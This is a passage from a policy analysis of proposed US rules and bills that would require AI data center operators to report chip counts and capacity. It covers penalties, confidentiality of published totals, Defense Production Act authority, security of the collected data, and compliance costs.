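Mayer Brown described penalties under the 2024 rule of up to $10,000 in fines and a year in prison. These are criminal penalties for willful violations, so the government would have had to prosecute to impose them. A US attorney seems very unlikely to take a cloud company to court over a late form, and without a prosecution the company would have paid nothing.

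The Paperwork Reduction Act also bars the government from penalizing anyone for ignoring a federal survey that lacks a valid approval number from the White House budget office. BIS planned to use the number it already had for its industry surveys. An agency without one faces a months-long approval process before it can collect information on data centers, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

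The 2026 bills rely on civil penalties, which agencies can impose on their own. Under the Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act, the Environmental Protection Agency would first ask an operator to correct the problem. If a report was still missing six months after its due date, the agency could impose a penalty based on the facility's size and the length of the delay. The bill doesn't specify an amount. The Data Center Oversight Act would allow fines of up to $1 million per day for missing, incomplete or misleading reports.

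A month at $1 million per day would be almost 2% of the cost of a cluster like CoreWeave's in Norway. The first bill's method is fairer to small owners, but six months is far too long for a quarterly total because the stock would grow by about 60% in that time.

Officials can also require reports in exchange for something companies want. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) January 2025 rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, gave approved data center operators easier access to chips if they met certain conditions. BIS removed most of that rule in November 2026 but kept the principle in its exemption for American buyers in the five countries. This works well for exports, but it wouldn't work for chips that American companies buy at home, because they don't need the government's permission.

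### What officials could publish

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act bars the government from publishing or disclosing the information it collects unless the president finds that withholding it is contrary to the national defense. BIS said in its proposal that it would treat everything companies submitted as confidential. The bureau has published combined results from other surveys, so the ban doesn't seem to prevent it from publishing totals as long as nobody can work out one company's figure from them.

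Statistical agencies normally withhold a total if a company could subtract its own figure and get a close estimate of a competitor's. Suppose American companies own 17 million H100e, of which Google has 5 million and the second-largest owner 4 million. The second-largest owner could subtract its own chips from the published total, but it would learn only that everyone else had 13 million, which is 2.6 times Google's figure. A national total would therefore be safe to publish, even though a few companies hold most of the capacity.

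Smaller totals would often fail the test. A figure for Tennessee would mostly show the capacity of SpaceXAI's two Memphis sites, and a figure for TPUs would mostly show Google's. Publishing the number of sites in each size band would be safer, but only two recorded sites have more than a million H100e, so the top band would have to start below that. Officials could publish a national total every quarter, rounded to the nearest million H100e, and a rough breakdown of sites by size once a year.

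The Artificial Intelligence Environmental Impacts Act would instead have the agency post each operator's report, except for confidential business information. This suits residents who want to know how much water a nearby data center uses. If the same form asked for chip counts, companies would almost certainly claim that the answers were confidential, and the public reports would omit the data needed to measure computing capacity.

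### Whether the Defense Production Act allows standing reports

Biden's order and the Act were the main legal basis for the proposal, according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024). The order is no longer in force, but a future president could use the Act again without asking Congress. Critics of the order argued that lawmakers had written the Act for wartime production and shortages, not for supervising a commercial technology.

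The text gives BIS a reasonable argument for counting computing clusters. It lets the president require reports that are "necessary or appropriate" for administering the Act, including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. A count of clusters fits that description fairly well, and BIS routinely asks about production, technology and investment in its surveys of other industries.

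However, the usual surveys are separate studies requested by other agencies, such as the Defense Department or NASA, while the AI reports would have continued every quarter with no end date. BIS also departed from those surveys by proposing to collect safety test results and descriptions of companies' security measures, which have less to do with industrial capacity.

Critics can also object to how BIS connected AI to defense. BIS relied partly on the Act's recognition that the competitiveness of American industry affects its ability to support the military. If that link is enough, the government could demand permanent reports from almost any large industry. A court might hesitate to accept that, particularly since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges need not defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

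Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on its legality. A periodic survey of computing capacity alone, limited to what a defense study needs, would probably have survived a challenge. The permanent rule, which included questions about models, was more vulnerable. Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them from time to time, which is awkward for a statistical series that needs to run for decades.

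A specific law would avoid the dispute, and Congress has shown that it can pass one. The new duty on utilities to report their sales to data centers doesn't rely on defense powers.

### Security, burden and usefulness

A central list of the country's largest AI sites would interest foreign intelligence services. Much of this information is already public, since Epoch AI has published the locations and estimated power of 99 sites worldwide. A government file would add exact chip counts, tenants and plans for the next six months. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it, and CCIA asked for safeguards.

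The answers about models would have been the most dangerous part of the file. BIS intended to ask developers how they protected their training runs and model weights against sophisticated attackers, and a thief could have used those answers to plan a break-in. A capacity form does not need this information, and if it were kept in a separate system with different staff, a leak of the compute figures would expose little more than a good analyst could estimate from outside.

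#### The cost to companies

SIIA warned that quarterly reports would be a significant operational burden for developers of advanced models. BIS estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year in total. If 15 companies shared that equally, each would need about 333 hours, or two months of one person's working time. Even at $200 an hour, the whole industry would spend $1 million a year, which is trivial compared with the cost of one cluster.

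Respondents would have spent most of those hours on questions about models. EIA expects its survey of data centers to take 8.7 hours per respondent, which is a better guide to how long a form about equipment would take.

Overlapping duties are a more reasonable complaint. Besides the two disclosure bills above, the U.S. House's *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department survey data centers' resource use. The Clean Cloud Act of 2025, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption*, would let the Environmental Protection Agency and EIA collect data on data centers' yearly electricity use. If several of these bills passed, one operator could have to give similar figures to three agencies on different dates.

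The cheapest solution would be to add questions about the type and number of chips to the survey that EIA has already proposed, which would also cover the small sites that a cluster threshold leaves out. The limits on how officials can use the survey answers would not prevent them from calculating a national total, but export officials who wanted to know which company owned a particular cluster would need a separate reporting duty.

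#### Whether compute is worth counting

In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected to the rule's use of computing thresholds. The usual argument against them is that the amount of compute behind a model is a weak indicator of how dangerous it is, since developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same number of operations.

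That is a strong argument against using a threshold to decide which models need safety tests, but a much weaker one against a census of chips, where officials want to measure compute itself and the threshold only determines who has to report. A lower threshold would mean more paperwork and a more complete total, but it would not subject any company to safety obligations.

Officials need owners' reports for some decisions because outside estimates of the stock are too imprecise. The estimates for September 2026, based on sales, scaled-up site records and electricity, run from 21.6 to 30 million H100e. That is precise enough for a speech about American leadership in AI, but not for allocating electricity to new data centers or negotiating a limit on computing capacity with another government. The gap of about 8 million H100e is larger than the five biggest American sites combined, and a form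 that takes a few hours to fill in would remove most of that uncertainty.
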